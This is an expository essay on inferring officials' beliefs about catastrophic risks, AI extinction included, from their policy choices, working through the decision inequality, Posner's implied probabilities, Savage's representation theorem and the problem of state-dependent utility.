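# Separating probability from stakes when inferring beliefs from policy choices

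## What does a policy choice show about a belief?

Governments regularly decide whether to pay for protection against disasters that may never come, such as pandemics, asteroid strikes or accidents with a new technology. They seldom publish a probability for the disaster when they decide, so observers who want to know how likely officials think it is tend to infer it from the decision. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want or believe from what they choose instead of what they say. But a choice depends on both beliefs and values, and the observer sees only the choice.

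The implicit-odds argument infers how likely officials think a catastrophe is from what they decline to do about it. If a government refuses to pay for a measure against an enormous catastrophe, the argument usually goes, its officials must think the catastrophe very unlikely, because they would have paid if they thought it at all likely. People often make the same inference about artificial intelligence by saying that if Washington really believed AI companies had a one-in-four chance of killing everyone, it would have shut them down by now. When an official answers that nobody can put a number on such a risk, proponents reply that declining to act is also a decision and makes sense only at some odds, so the official has accepted those odds whether or not anyone states them. The argument is partly right, but it shows a good deal less than its users usually want.

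### From bets to policies

A credence is a degree of belief in an event, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The simplest way to measure one is to offer a bet, an idea that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. If $30 is the most that someone will pay for it, her credence in rain is apparently 0.3. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that economists prefer to infer beliefs from preferences rather than ask about them, partly because this is meant to pick out the beliefs on which a person is ready to act. He adds that an outsider might care about a person's beliefs because the person may be an expert whose opinion would help the outsider decide something. People look at governments this way because officials may have seen intelligence that the public has not.

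The price of the ticket equals the chooser's credence only if each extra dollar adds the same utility, where utility is a number for how much she values an outcome. Somebody who hates losing money might offer $20 while thinking rain 30% likely. Baccelli notes that de Finetti's method worked for bettors who were neutral about risk. Daniel Ellsberg described the general difficulty in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Choices reveal both a person's expectations and her preferences for outcomes, he wrote, and "there is a problem of distinguishing between these". He thought an observer could solve this problem by looking at the right choices, provided the chooser obeyed certain axioms, the best known of which are Leonard Savage's.

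It is harder to infer a belief from a policy than from a bet for two further reasons. First, a bettor's prize is printed on the ticket, but there is no such record of a catastrophe's stakes, meaning how much worse things are for the chooser if the event happens than if it does not. Choosers can differ enormously about those stakes. Second, a government buys protection to make the event less likely, whereas a bet on rain isn't meant to change the weather. The government's decision therefore also depends on efficacy, the share of the event's probability that the policy would remove.

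### The decision inequality

*The Bayesian Mindset*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, gives the example of travel insurance that costs $10. The traveller thinks there is a 1% chance of using it, in which case it would bring a $500 refund. The expected refund is $5, so the insurance is a bad buy. An onlooker who knows the price and the refund but not the traveller's credence sees the traveller refuse, and can work out that refusing makes sense at any credence up to 2%, which is $10 divided by $500. The refusal therefore gives the onlooker only an upper limit on the credence. The traveller's actual credence was half that limit, and a traveller with a credence of one in a million would also have refused.

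The value of prevention, unlike that of insurance, depends on efficacy. John Mueller and Mark Stewart, writing in Slate about security spending, give the example of a dangerous curve in a road. An analyst estimates the yearly probability of an accident, the harm an accident does, and how far a measure would reduce either one. Warning signs make accidents rarer, and a crash barrier makes them less harmful. The benefit is the product of the three estimates, and the measure is worth having if its benefit exceeds its cost.

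In symbols, let p be the government's credence in the catastrophe if it does nothing, L the loss if the catastrophe happens (the stakes, in money), e the efficacy of the policy and C its cost. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. If it acts, the probability falls to p × (1 − e), so it expects to lose p × (1 − e) × L and pays C besides. Acting is better when

p × (1 − e) × L + C < p × L,

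which simplifies to the decision inequality:

p × e × L > C.

This assumes that the government values every dollar equally, as de Finetti's bettors had to, that the policy works only by lowering the probability, and that waiting has no value of its own. Under these assumptions, a government that declines to act shows that p × e × L is at most C, so p ≤ C / (e × L).

Suppose a policy would cost $200 billion and cut the probability of a catastrophe worth $100 trillion by a tenth. Its expected benefit is $10 trillion multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe, which exceeds the cost if that probability is above 2%. An observer could infer from a government's inaction that it puts the probability at 2% or less, but that inference depends on the observer's own figures for the policy's cost, the reduction in risk and the damage from the catastrophe.

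| Cost (C) | Loss (L) | Efficacy (e) | What inaction implies about p |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $100 trillion | 10% | at most 2% |
| $200 billion | $100 trillion | 1% | at most 20% |
| $200 billion | $10 trillion | 10% | at most 20% |
| $2 trillion | $100 trillion | 10% | at most 20% |
| $200 billion | $10 trillion | 1% | nothing (the formula gives 200%) |
| $200 billion | $100 trillion | 0 | nothing |

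A tenfold change in any one of the three can raise the ceiling from 2% to 20%, and two such changes together remove it. With the original cost and loss, a government that thought the policy would remove at most 0.2% of the probability would have no reason to adopt it, even if it were certain that the catastrophe was coming. People who argue about restraining AI can easily differ tenfold over what a restriction in one country would achieve.

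The common comparison with aircraft obscures this. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI lab a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while in ordinary life almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane. An airline that kept flying a plane would indeed give good evidence that it did not believe in a 10% chance of a crash, because grounding the plane would remove the whole risk of its crashing and cost little compared with the loss of everyone aboard. With e at 100% and C small, the upper bound on p is low, so a refusal to ground the plane is very informative. People who apply this intuition to AI also assume that e is 100%, usually without saying so.

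### Dividing spending by loss

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, gave the best-developed version of the implied-probability calculation in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, where he called it inverse cost-benefit analysis. According to *The Big One* (Parson 2007), Posner divided a country's annual spending on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, and treated the result as the annual probability implied by the spending. In a talk covered in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, he put the loss from a plague that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion and federal research spending against it at $2 billion a year, which implies an annual probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the true probability was much higher and concluded that the country was spending too little.

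That is a criticism of a budget, and it doesn't require anyone in government to believe the odds are 1 in 500,000. The implicit-odds argument goes further and treats the quotient as the officials' opinion. Even as a description of the budget, the number depends heavily on which spending is counted. Reason objected that intelligence work, military action against terrorists and ordinary biotechnology also protect against plagues, and guessed that the full total implied odds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. On that guess, including the other spending raises the implied probability at least fiftyfold without any change in anyone's beliefs about terrorists.

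A yearly budget does have one advantage over a yes-or-no decision. A government can turn spending up or down, so an observer who assumes that it has chosen the best level gets an equation instead of a ceiling. Parson works out which equation. Let the probability P fall as spending E rises, according to P = k × E^(−a), where k is a constant and a is the percentage by which the probability falls when spending rises by 1%. The government wants to minimise E + P × L, the spending plus the expected loss. At the minimum, the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, and this gives

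E / L = a × P.

So Posner's quotient equals the probability only if a is 1. If extra spending does little, say a = 0.1, a government that spends the ideal amount must hold a credence ten times the quotient. If no available measure can reduce the probability, the best budget is zero however likely the disaster is.

Asteroids are a useful check because astronomers can estimate the probability of an impact independently. By Parson's account, about $4 million a year went to the problem, and Posner valued the loss from a two-kilometre asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion. Dividing the spending by the loss gives an implied probability of about 1 in 800 million a year, but the estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000. It is much easier to suppose that officials valued the harm less than Posner did, doubted that more money would help, or had not thought much about it than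 that they privately put the probability three thousand times lower than astronomers did. If we instead hold the probability at 1 in 250,000, spending $4 million a year implies a loss of $1 trillion, or about $670 for each death, and the budget gives no reason to prefer the first calculation to this one.

Economists sometimes argue about how people value harm. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* describes a dispute between Martin Weitzman, who held that some unlikely outcomes are too disastrous for cost-benefit analysis, and William Nordhaus, who objected that Weitzman was assuming societies so averse to risk that they would spend without limit. Two people could have this dispute even if they agreed about every probability.

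### Declining to name a number

The implicit-odds argument works only as a consistency test. By not acting, a government commits itself to some combination of p, e, L and C for which p × e × L is no greater than C, and infinitely many combinations qualify, including some with p close to 1. But suppose its officials also accept, on the record, that the policy would remove 10% of the probability, that the loss would be $100 trillion and that the cost is $200 billion. They cannot then consistently say that the catastrophe is 10% likely, because at that credence the policy is worth $1 trillion. Even if they refuse to discuss p, they are acting as if it were 2% or less. The argument has very little force against officials who haven't accepted the other three values.

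Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI have no adequate basis. In the forecasting tournament they consider the best of its kind, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among practised forecasters. They conclude that governments should not use such numbers and should reject policies that restrict AI development. A reader commented on the essay that uncertainty weakens the case against restriction as well as the case for it. This is close to the implicit-odds argument, on which someone who rejects all the probabilities cannot know that restriction is a mistake.

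But Narayanan and Kapoor answer this in the essay by saying that restrictions are likely to *increase* the risk. That means they think e is negative, and if e is negative, a restriction isn't worthwhile at any credence. We therefore can't infer anything about p from their opposition. The reader's complaint still has some force, but it applies to e instead, since a confident claim that a policy would backfire needs evidence just as a confident claim about extinction does. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a limit on what a government may do, and it fits into the inequality only awkwardly, as a very large C.

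None of this is a reason for officials to avoid probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* makes a good case that people can state credences for one-off events, and that a percentage is the clearest way to express even a lightly held opinion. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, argues that foreign policy officials often try to avoid assessing uncertainty, that this habit damages high-stakes decisions, and that sound choices sometimes logically require such assessments. Even if both are right, some actual choices may not be based on a probability, because people may choose badly or by some other rule. Ellsberg gives the example of someone who is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails. She may think them equally likely, or she may have no probabilities in mind and be comparing only the worst outcome of each bet, which is the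 same for both.

Inattention can produce the same behaviour. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, writes that many decision-makers now know AI might pose catastrophic risks, but wonders how vividly they imagine what this would mean. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* similarly describes machine-learning researchers' inaction as resting less on confidence that things will go well than an outsider might expect. If Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, are right that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more spending on catastrophic risk, then governments that spend little either dispute the inputs or are not following the analysis, and an outsider can't tell which from their budgets.

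### Why more observations may not help

Even an unlimited amount of the available data could not single out one value for the government's credence, p. Economists call this a failure of identification. If an observer could offer a government the same protective policy at every price, and the government bought it below $150 billion and refused it above, the observer would learn that p × e × L is exactly $150 billion. But p could be 1.5%, with an efficacy e of 10% and a loss L of $100 trillion, or 15%, with an efficacy of 1% and the same loss. Repeating the offers would not help, because the government would switch at $150 billion each time.

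To learn more, the observer needs choices in which one factor changes while the others stay fixed, or in which someone other than the chooser sets the stakes, as the seller of a betting ticket does. Theorists disagree about whether any set of choices, however rich, could separate credence from utility. In practice, governments make choices one at a time, at a single price and bundled with other business, and nobody can rerun them with the policy's efficacy changed.

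## How does Savage's theorem get one probability out of preferences?

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, proved the best-known theorem about inferring probabilities from choices. He showed that if a person's preferences meet seven conditions, she chooses as if she assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and ranked her options by expected utility, the average of an option's possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. This kind of result is called a representation theorem. Savage also concluded that only one set of probabilities fits her preferences. If so, an observer who saw enough of her choices could work out her credences without knowing anything about her values in advance. The proof is sound, but the probabilities are unique only under an assumption about utility that no choice between options can test.

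### States, acts and consequences

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) starts from three definitions. A state is a way the world might be, described with nothing relevant left out. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act assigns a consequence to each state. His example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five, but leaves a saucer to wash.

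The cook may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil an omelet. Savage handles this by dividing the states further, into four, according to whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the rest. A government's doubts about whether a policy would work fit into the framework in the same way.

| Act | The catastrophe would happen whatever the government did | It would happen only if the government did nothing | It would not happen anyway |
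|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the policy | catastrophe, cost paid | no catastrophe, cost paid | no catastrophe, cost paid |
| Do nothing | catastrophe | catastrophe | no catastrophe |

The credence p in the decision inequality is the sum of the government's credences in the first two columns. Efficacy is the middle column's share of that sum. The policy prevents a loss only in the middle column, so its expected benefit is p × e × L, as before. (A fourth column would be needed for a policy that might cause the catastrophe.)

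Savage assumes that the person has preferences among all the acts anyone could construct by assigning consequences to states, not just among the available ones. These include constant acts, which give the same consequence in every state. For example, one constant act would give "no catastrophe, nothing paid" in all three columns of the table. No government could ever choose that act, because the catastrophe happens in the first column whatever anyone does. Savage still needs constant acts, because he defines a preference for one consequence over another as a preference between the constant acts that yield them.

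### From preferences to "more likely than"

Savage's first postulate, P1, is that the person can rank all acts and that her ranking is transitive, meaning that if she doesn't prefer f to g and doesn't prefer g to h, she doesn't prefer f to h.

The second, P2, comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. A businessman considering a property before a presidential election decides that he would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. He should therefore buy it without waiting to find out. P2 turns this into a rule about acts. Suppose two tickets pay different prizes if it rains and the same prize if it stays dry. Under P2, a person's preference between them does not depend on what the dry-weather prize is. An observer can therefore treat her preference between the tickets as her preference given rain, without waiting for rain or asking her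 to imagine it.

Savage calls an event null if the person is indifferent between all acts given that event, so that she doesn't care what she would receive if it happened. He takes this to mean that she considers the event virtually impossible.

P3 says that if a person prefers one consequence to another, she must also prefer it given any event that isn't null. Savage himself raised an obvious counterexample. Someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket and prefers the bathing suit, but would switch if he learned that the picnic would not be near water. Savage answered that owning a bathing suit is not a consequence in his sense. The consequences are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while one's friends swim. He thought that consequences described this fully keep their ranking whatever happens.

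P4 is the step that derives beliefs from preferences. A man takes a brown egg and a white egg from his icebox, and we want to know which he thinks is more likely to be good. We ask him to pick one, offer him a dollar if it turns out to be good, and promise to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens. If he bets on the brown egg, Savage says that it is more probable to him that the brown egg is good. Under P4, he would make the same choice for any other prize worth having, so we must infer the same belief whether the prize is a penny or a dollar. Without the promise to replace the eggs, the man would care about them for his breakfast as well as for the bet, and nobody can make a comparable promise about a pandemic.

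*On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) shows how P4 can fail, using the example of a life insurance customer who cares about money both if he lives and if he dies, but is more averse to risk about money that arrives after his death. If he lives, the utility of a sum is the number of dollars. If he dies, it is the square root of that number. Suppose he assigns a probability of 1/20 to F, an event in which he lives, and 1/3 to G, an event in which he dies. A $100 prize has an expected utility of 5 on F and 3.33 on G, so he bets on F. A $25 prize has an expected utility of 1.25 on F and 1.67 on G, so he bets on G. Because his choice changes with the size of the prize, an observer can't infer from his bets which event he thinks is more likely, even though he has a definite probability for each.

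P5 requires only that the person prefer at least one consequence to another, since nobody can infer beliefs from the bets of someone who is indifferent to every prize.

From these five postulates, Savage proved that the order he had defined behaves as "no more likely than" should. It ranks all events, with no event below the impossible one and the certain event above the impossible one. If two events are both incompatible with a third, adding the third to each of them does not change their order. For example, a consolation prize that pays if the third event happens doesn't change which of the first two the person would rather bet on.

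### From an order to a number

A person may think rain more likely than snow without there being any fact about how much more likely, so ranking events by likelihood is not enough to give them numerical probabilities. Savage's sixth postulate allows the ranking to determine those numbers. If she considers event C more likely than event B, Savage assumes she could divide the world into pieces so unlikely that C would still seem more likely than B combined with any one of them. She could do this with repeated coin tosses. After enough tosses, any particular sequence of heads and tails is so unlikely that adding it to B would not make B seem as likely as C.

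An observer could then approximate her probability for rain by comparing bets on rain with bets on coin tosses. Ten tosses of a coin she considers fair have 1,024 possible sequences, all equally likely to her. Suppose she would rather stake a prize on rain than on a set of 307 sequences, but would rather stake it on a set of 308 sequences than on rain. Her probability for rain must then lie between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. More tosses would narrow the range. Savage's proof uses the same idea. He divides the world into n pieces of almost equal likelihood and counts how many can be combined without becoming more probable than the event. He defines the event's probability as the limit of this count divided by n as n grows.

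Once there are probabilities, utilities follow from choices among gambles. If a person is indifferent between getting a consequence for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best consequence and a 40% chance of the worst, the utility of the certain consequence is 60% of the way from the worst to the best. The seventh postulate, P7, extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

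Savage and Peter Fishburn later discovered that the seven postulates together imply an upper and a lower limit on utility. The theorem therefore does not cover anyone who regards human extinction as infinitely bad. Savage doubted that people have such preferences. He remarked that immediate death cannot have infinitely negative utility for anyone who would cross the street to greet a friend, although people often say it does.

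Savage also called the postulates "a crude and shallow empirical theory" of what people do. He mainly used them to check his own decisions for consistency, as one might use the rules of logic. But someone who infers a government's credence from its conduct needs the postulates to be true of the government. Even with an ideal chooser, a single decision reveals little. In Savage's example, a hot man can have a swim, a shower or a beer. If he takes the swim, his choice doesn't show whether he prefers the shower or the beer. W. Allen Wallis suggested to Savage that an experimenter could ask the man to rank all three, then draw two at random and give him the one he had ranked higher.

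### What exactly is unique

For a finite number of states, which keeps the notation simple (Savage's own theorem requires infinitely many), the result is this. There is a probability P for each state s and a utility u for each consequence such that the person likes act f at least as much as act g exactly when

Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) × u(g(s)),

where f(s) is the consequence that f gives in state s, and each sum runs over all the states. P is unique. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, so u can be replaced by au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius can be replaced by Fahrenheit.

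In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) describes this standard statement as correct but "significantly incomplete". The function u in the formula takes only a consequence as its input, so a hundred dollars has the same utility whether or not there has been a catastrophe. This assumption, that a consequence is worth the same in every state, is called state-independent utility. When it fails, utility is state-dependent. Savage proved that only one P fits the preferences if u is state-independent, but many other probabilities fit the same preferences equally well if u may vary with the state.

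Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a simpler version of the theorem in 1963 that rests on the same assumption. As lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain, they let the consequence of an act be a lottery with known odds, such as a spin of a roulette wheel. An observer can then measure someone's credence in rain by finding the roulette chance of a prize that she values exactly as much as getting the prize if it rains. Standard conditions on preferences imply that she values an act by adding up one term for each state. Anscombe and Aumann then assume that she ranks the lotteries the same way in every non-null state, which makes each term equal to a common utility function multiplied by a positive weight for that state, plus a constant. They scale the weights to add up to 1 and call them probabilities. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that they impose state-independence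 in order to split the terms into probability and utility. But a state's weight may be large either because she thinks the state likely or because she cares more about what she gets there.

### The rescaling argument

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.1 in a catastrophe, and an extra dollar would be worth ten times as much to her if it happens, perhaps because she would need it for food. She can choose between $100 if the catastrophe happens and $100 if it doesn't. The first prize has a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the second has a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she chooses the first. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way will conclude that she thinks the catastrophe more likely than not. The observer's estimate will be 1 / 1.9, or about 0.53.

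| Description of the same woman | Credence × worth of a dollar in the catastrophe | Credence × worth of a dollar otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Money is worth ten times as much in the catastrophe | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Money is worth the same everywhere | 0.526 × 1 = 0.526 | 0.474 × 1 = 0.474 |

Each number in the second row is the corresponding number in the first divided by 1.9, so both descriptions rank every ticket in the same order. Adding a roulette wheel doesn't distinguish them either. A roulette ticket with chance r of winning $100 pays in both states, so its weight is r × 1.9, and she is indifferent between it and the catastrophe ticket when r is 0.526.

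In general, we can multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, which can differ between states, and then divide the results by their total, K, so that they add up to 1. If we then divide the utility of every consequence in each state by the number used for that state, each product of probability and utility is its old value divided by K. The expected utility of every act is therefore also divided by K, so no preference changes.

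Baccelli concludes that, by choosing suitable multipliers, an observer can replace the original probabilities with any others that give every state some positive probability. We could therefore describe everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates as having the same beliefs, with every state equally likely, and attribute all differences in their behaviour to utility.

P3 and P4 do not prevent this. They are meant to stop the value of prizes from varying with the state, but they rule out only some kinds of variation. P3 excludes a person who would rather be rich than poor in ordinary times but would rather be poor after a catastrophe. P4 excludes Karni and Schmeidler's insurance customer, whose attitude to risk changes when he dies. But if a catastrophe makes every gain in money ten times as valuable, larger prizes are still better than smaller ones, and a prize halfway in value between two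 others is still halfway between them. The woman's preferences therefore satisfy both postulates, as do those of someone for whom money loses nine-tenths of its value in a catastrophe.

Her bets also can't show how bad she thinks the catastrophe is. Subtracting a million units of utility from everything that could happen to her in the catastrophe lowers the expected utility of all her tickets by the same amount, 100,000 units at a credence of 0.1, so their order doesn't change. Two people could therefore place identical bets on a catastrophe even if one considers it a nuisance and the other considers it the end of everything worth having. Such bets determine neither the stakes nor the credence, but they do show which prizes she prefers within each non-null state and how averse she is to risk there. Baccelli argues that for most decision theorists this is all there is to measuring utility.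 He understandably finds it odd that choices should determine so much about a person's desires and so little about her beliefs.

An even bet isn't enough to establish someone's credence. Suppose she is always indifferent to swapping the prize she gets if E happens with the prize she gets if it doesn't. Her credence in E could be 1/2, but Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that it could equally be 1/3, with prizes worth twice as much to her when E happens. Frank Ramsey had tried to avoid this difficulty by looking for an "ethically neutral" event, one whose occurrence doesn't matter to the chooser for its own sake. In Baccelli's view, assuming that such an event exists largely assumes the problem away.

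Jacques Drèze had drawn attention to the problem by 1961, and Herman Rubin and Kenneth Arrow were also among the first to state it. Savage's theorem is a valid proof that one probability function fits the preferences when utility is state-independent, but people read too much into it when they conclude that preferences alone reveal one probability function. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who describes state-independent utility as a convention that "is not implied by the axioms". Baccelli shows that without this convention, we can infer from Savage's postulates only that a person's credence in a non-null event is greater than 0, and not which of two such events she thinks more likely.

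### Dollars and yen

Two ordinary descriptions of the same preferences can give different probabilities, and there may be no sensible way to tell which is right. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane (1990) gave an example in *State-Dependent Utilities* with three states, in which a dollar is worth 100, 125 and 150 yen. A trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first state only, in the second only and in the third only. The sums are small enough that we can treat utility as proportional to money. If a dollar is worth the same to the trader in all three states, the probabilities must be 1/3 each.

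Now describe the same tickets in yen. The trader is indifferent between 100 yen in the first state, 125 yen in the second and 150 yen in the third, because each of those sums is a dollar. If we assume instead that a yen is worth the same in every state, the probabilities must satisfy

100 × P(first) = 125 × P(second) = 150 × P(third),

which gives about 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270. A larger prize is needed in the third state to make up for its lower probability.

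Both sets of probabilities come from the same preferences, and an observer who used Savage's method with either currency would find all the method's postulates satisfied. But the two assumptions about the value of money can't both be right, because a dollar and a yen can't both keep a constant value across states if the exchange rate between them varies. An American might think it natural to treat the dollar's value as constant, and a Japanese trader might think the same of the yen. We could try to avoid both currencies by asking what the money would buy, but then we would need to know how much the trader wants those goods in each state, which is the information we lacked in the first place.

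The example of the woman and the catastrophe raises the same problem. An observer who measures her prizes in dollars infers that her probability of the catastrophe is 0.53. If the observer instead uses units of constant value to her, counting a dollar as ten units in the catastrophe and one unit otherwise, the inferred probability is 0.1. The observer can't tell from her choices which unit has constant value.

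### Small worlds

Savage ran into a version of this problem. In his theory, strictly speaking, a person makes only one decision in her life, how to live, and takes every possible state of the world into account. He thought this was "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand. Real people divide that decision into manageable ones, which he called small worlds, and he wanted to know when the probabilities they use in a small world are right.

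Savage's example is Jones, who has a thousand dollars and can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep the money. We would usually treat owning the convertible as a consequence. In the grand world it is an act with uncertain results, because how much Jones will enjoy the car depends on whether he manages to arrange a long vacation somewhere warm and scenic. Savage concluded that people must treat such acts as consequences in ordinary decisions, and that a true consequence is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated".

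Suppose Jones thinks he is 50% likely to take the vacation and would get three times as much out of a convertible if he did. He will prefer a lottery ticket that wins a convertible if he takes the vacation to one that wins a convertible if he doesn't. The tickets' values to him are in the ratio 0.5 × 3 to 0.5 × 1, so an observer who treats the convertible as a fixed prize will give the vacation a probability of 0.75. If the vacation tripled the value of every prize Jones could win, compared with winning nothing, his choices in the small world could satisfy all of Savage's postulates and still yield 0.75, when the grand-world probability is 0.5. This is the rescaling argument again, with 3 as the multiplier. Savage knew that a small world could satisfy his postulates and have the wrong probabilities. He thought this was unlikely to mislead anyone in practice, but he admitted that he could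 not find a usable test for it and took this as a reason for caution.

Government decisions are small worlds too. When officials compare the cost of a policy with the lives and property it might save, how much they value those lives and that property may depend on what else happens in the catastrophe. An analyst can make the small world larger by listing more of these effects, but can never be certain that the list is complete.

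### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

Aumann put the objection to Savage in a letter that Drèze printed in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. He argued that the value of a prize may depend on the event a person is betting on, as when a Mr Smith's wife is about to have a dangerous operation. Savage replied, much as he had about the bathing suit, that Aumann had described the consequences too briefly, since receiving $50 with his wife alive and receiving $50 with his wife dead are different consequences for Mr Smith.

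This reply has merit. It is much more plausible that "$50 with his wife dead" has a fixed value than that $50 does, and if we describe consequences fully enough, the state can hardly change their value. But Baccelli raises two objections. First, Savage's framework requires preferences among all acts, including the constant act that gives "$50 with his wife alive" even in the state in which she dies. No one can offer Mr Smith that act, and it isn't clear what it would mean for him to choose it. Second, if we redescribe consequences whenever their value seems to depend on the state, nothing could count as a violation of P3 or P4, although Savage proposed them as conditions that a person's preferences might fail to meet.

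The same difficulty arises for the government in the table. If the consequences are sums of money, an observer could in principle offer officials bets on the catastrophe and see which ones they take, but would have to know how much a dollar is worth to them if the catastrophe happens. If the consequences are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", their values may well be fixed, but to find the government's probability by Savage's method, the observer would need to know how it ranks acts that avert the catastrophe in a state where nothing can avert it.

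## What if the event changes what everything else is worth?

Even if Mr Smith knows exactly how likely his wife is to survive an operation, perhaps because he is a surgeon, his bets on the result can mislead an observer about what he believes. Baccelli considers four versions of this case. In each, the operation will either cure Mrs Smith or kill her, and the observer offers Mr Smith prizes of up to $100 on one result or the other. If she lives, x dollars have a utility of x for him. The versions differ in how much he would value money if she died.

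### Four husbands

The cautious husband would lose his taste for risk without his wife, so the utility of x dollars would fall from x to √x. He thinks her death is 50% likely. For a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death than on her surviving and a one-in-five draw succeeding, which is only 10% likely. For a $100 prize, he would choose the 10% bet. His bets violate Savage's fourth postulate in the same way as the life insurance customer's.

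The ascetic husband would turn to prayer if his wife died, and money would become a burden to him, so x dollars would have a utility of −x instead of x. He thinks her death has a probability of 1/3. Before the operation, he still prefers more money to less, because receiving x dollars for certain has an expected utility of 2x/3 − x/3 = x/3. But a ticket that pays $1 only if she dies has an expected utility of −1/3, so he would rather have a ticket that can never pay. Savage's method therefore implies that he considers her death less likely than an impossible event. His preferences violate Savage's third postulate, though Baccelli shows that they satisfy the fourth.

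An observer who collected enough bets from either man would notice that something was wrong. The other two husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so an observer would not notice this from their bets.

Suppose a husband would be so devastated by his wife's death that nothing would matter to him, so every sum of money would have the same utility. A ticket that pays $100 if she dies is then worth nothing to him, and he would swap it for one that pays a cent if she lives. Savage's method therefore assigns him a credence of 0 in her death, even though he thinks it 50% likely.

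If his wife died, the downhearted husband would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, so x dollars would have a utility of x/2 instead of x. He too thinks her death 50% likely. He is indifferent between $100 if she dies and $50 if she lives, since each has an expected utility of 25. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him either way will conclude that he thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die.

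| Husband | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His credence in her death | What Savage's method infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | no consistent order of likelihood |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | less likely than the impossible |
| Devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The devastated husband is an extreme version of the downhearted one. Suppose a dollar is worth k times as much to Mr Smith if his wife dies as it is if she lives. The observer then infers odds of her death that are k times the odds Mr Smith believes. If Mr Smith believes the odds are 1 to 1 and k is 1/2, the observer infers odds of 1 to 2, a probability of 1/3. If k is 1/100, the inferred probability is about 1%, and if k is 0, it is 0. The rescaling argument applies here too, but when k is 0 the observer can't recover Mr Smith's odds even if told the value of k, because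 zero times any odds is zero.

### Two ways for an event to be null

Savage gives every null event a probability of 0, which treats two kinds of indifference that Baccelli identifies as if they were the same. An event is "cognitively" null if the person thinks it impossible. It is "conatively" null, from a word for wanting or striving, if nothing she could receive in it would matter to her. If a woman thinks her wife is quite likely to die, but would be too devastated to care about any winnings if that happened, the death is conatively null for her. A man who is certain his wife will live, but who would still enjoy money if she died, would place exactly the same bets.

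Baccelli also describes a political expert in a remote country who believes a particular candidate will win the election. She opposes him so passionately that no payment would matter to her if he won. A foreigner who relied on her bets would conclude that the candidate had no chance, and would do better to ask her what she believes.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a catastrophe will make all money worthless to her, a 30% chance of an economic boom and a 20% chance of a slump. If a dollar is worth the same to her in a boom as in a slump, she will bet as if the boom were 60% likely and the slump 40%. Somebody who thinks the catastrophe is impossible, the boom 60% likely and the slump 40% likely will place the same bets. An observer can learn from these bets how likely each of them thinks a boom is relative to a slump, but not how likely either of them thinks the catastrophe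 is.

### Extinction

Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be alive to spend the winnings. Suppose a bookmaker sells a ticket that pays $1 million if humanity dies out before 2030. Someone who thinks this is 60% likely has no more reason to buy the ticket than someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion. Both would sell such tickets for a dollar each, since neither would have to pay out. We therefore can't infer how likely people think extinction is from their willingness to bet on it.

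People buy life insurance so their families will have money after they die, but extinction would leave no families to receive it.

A catastrophe that people survive can cause the opposite error. The woman in the rescaling example needed money ten times as much in a catastrophe, so her bets made it look 53% likely when she thought it was 10% likely. As a catastrophe gets worse, the credence an observer infers may therefore rise at first, because survivors need money more, and then fall towards 0, because there is less to buy and fewer people are left to buy it. An observer can't tell whether bets overstate or understate the bettors' credence without knowing how bad they expect the catastrophe to be.

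### Bets on the end of the world

A pessimist can still make a worthwhile bet on the end of the world if the money comes first. Someone who expects disaster can take a dollar today from someone who doesn't (Econlib, 2012). The pessimist has the dollar before any disaster, and repays it with the normal rate of return and a little extra only if the disaster doesn't come.

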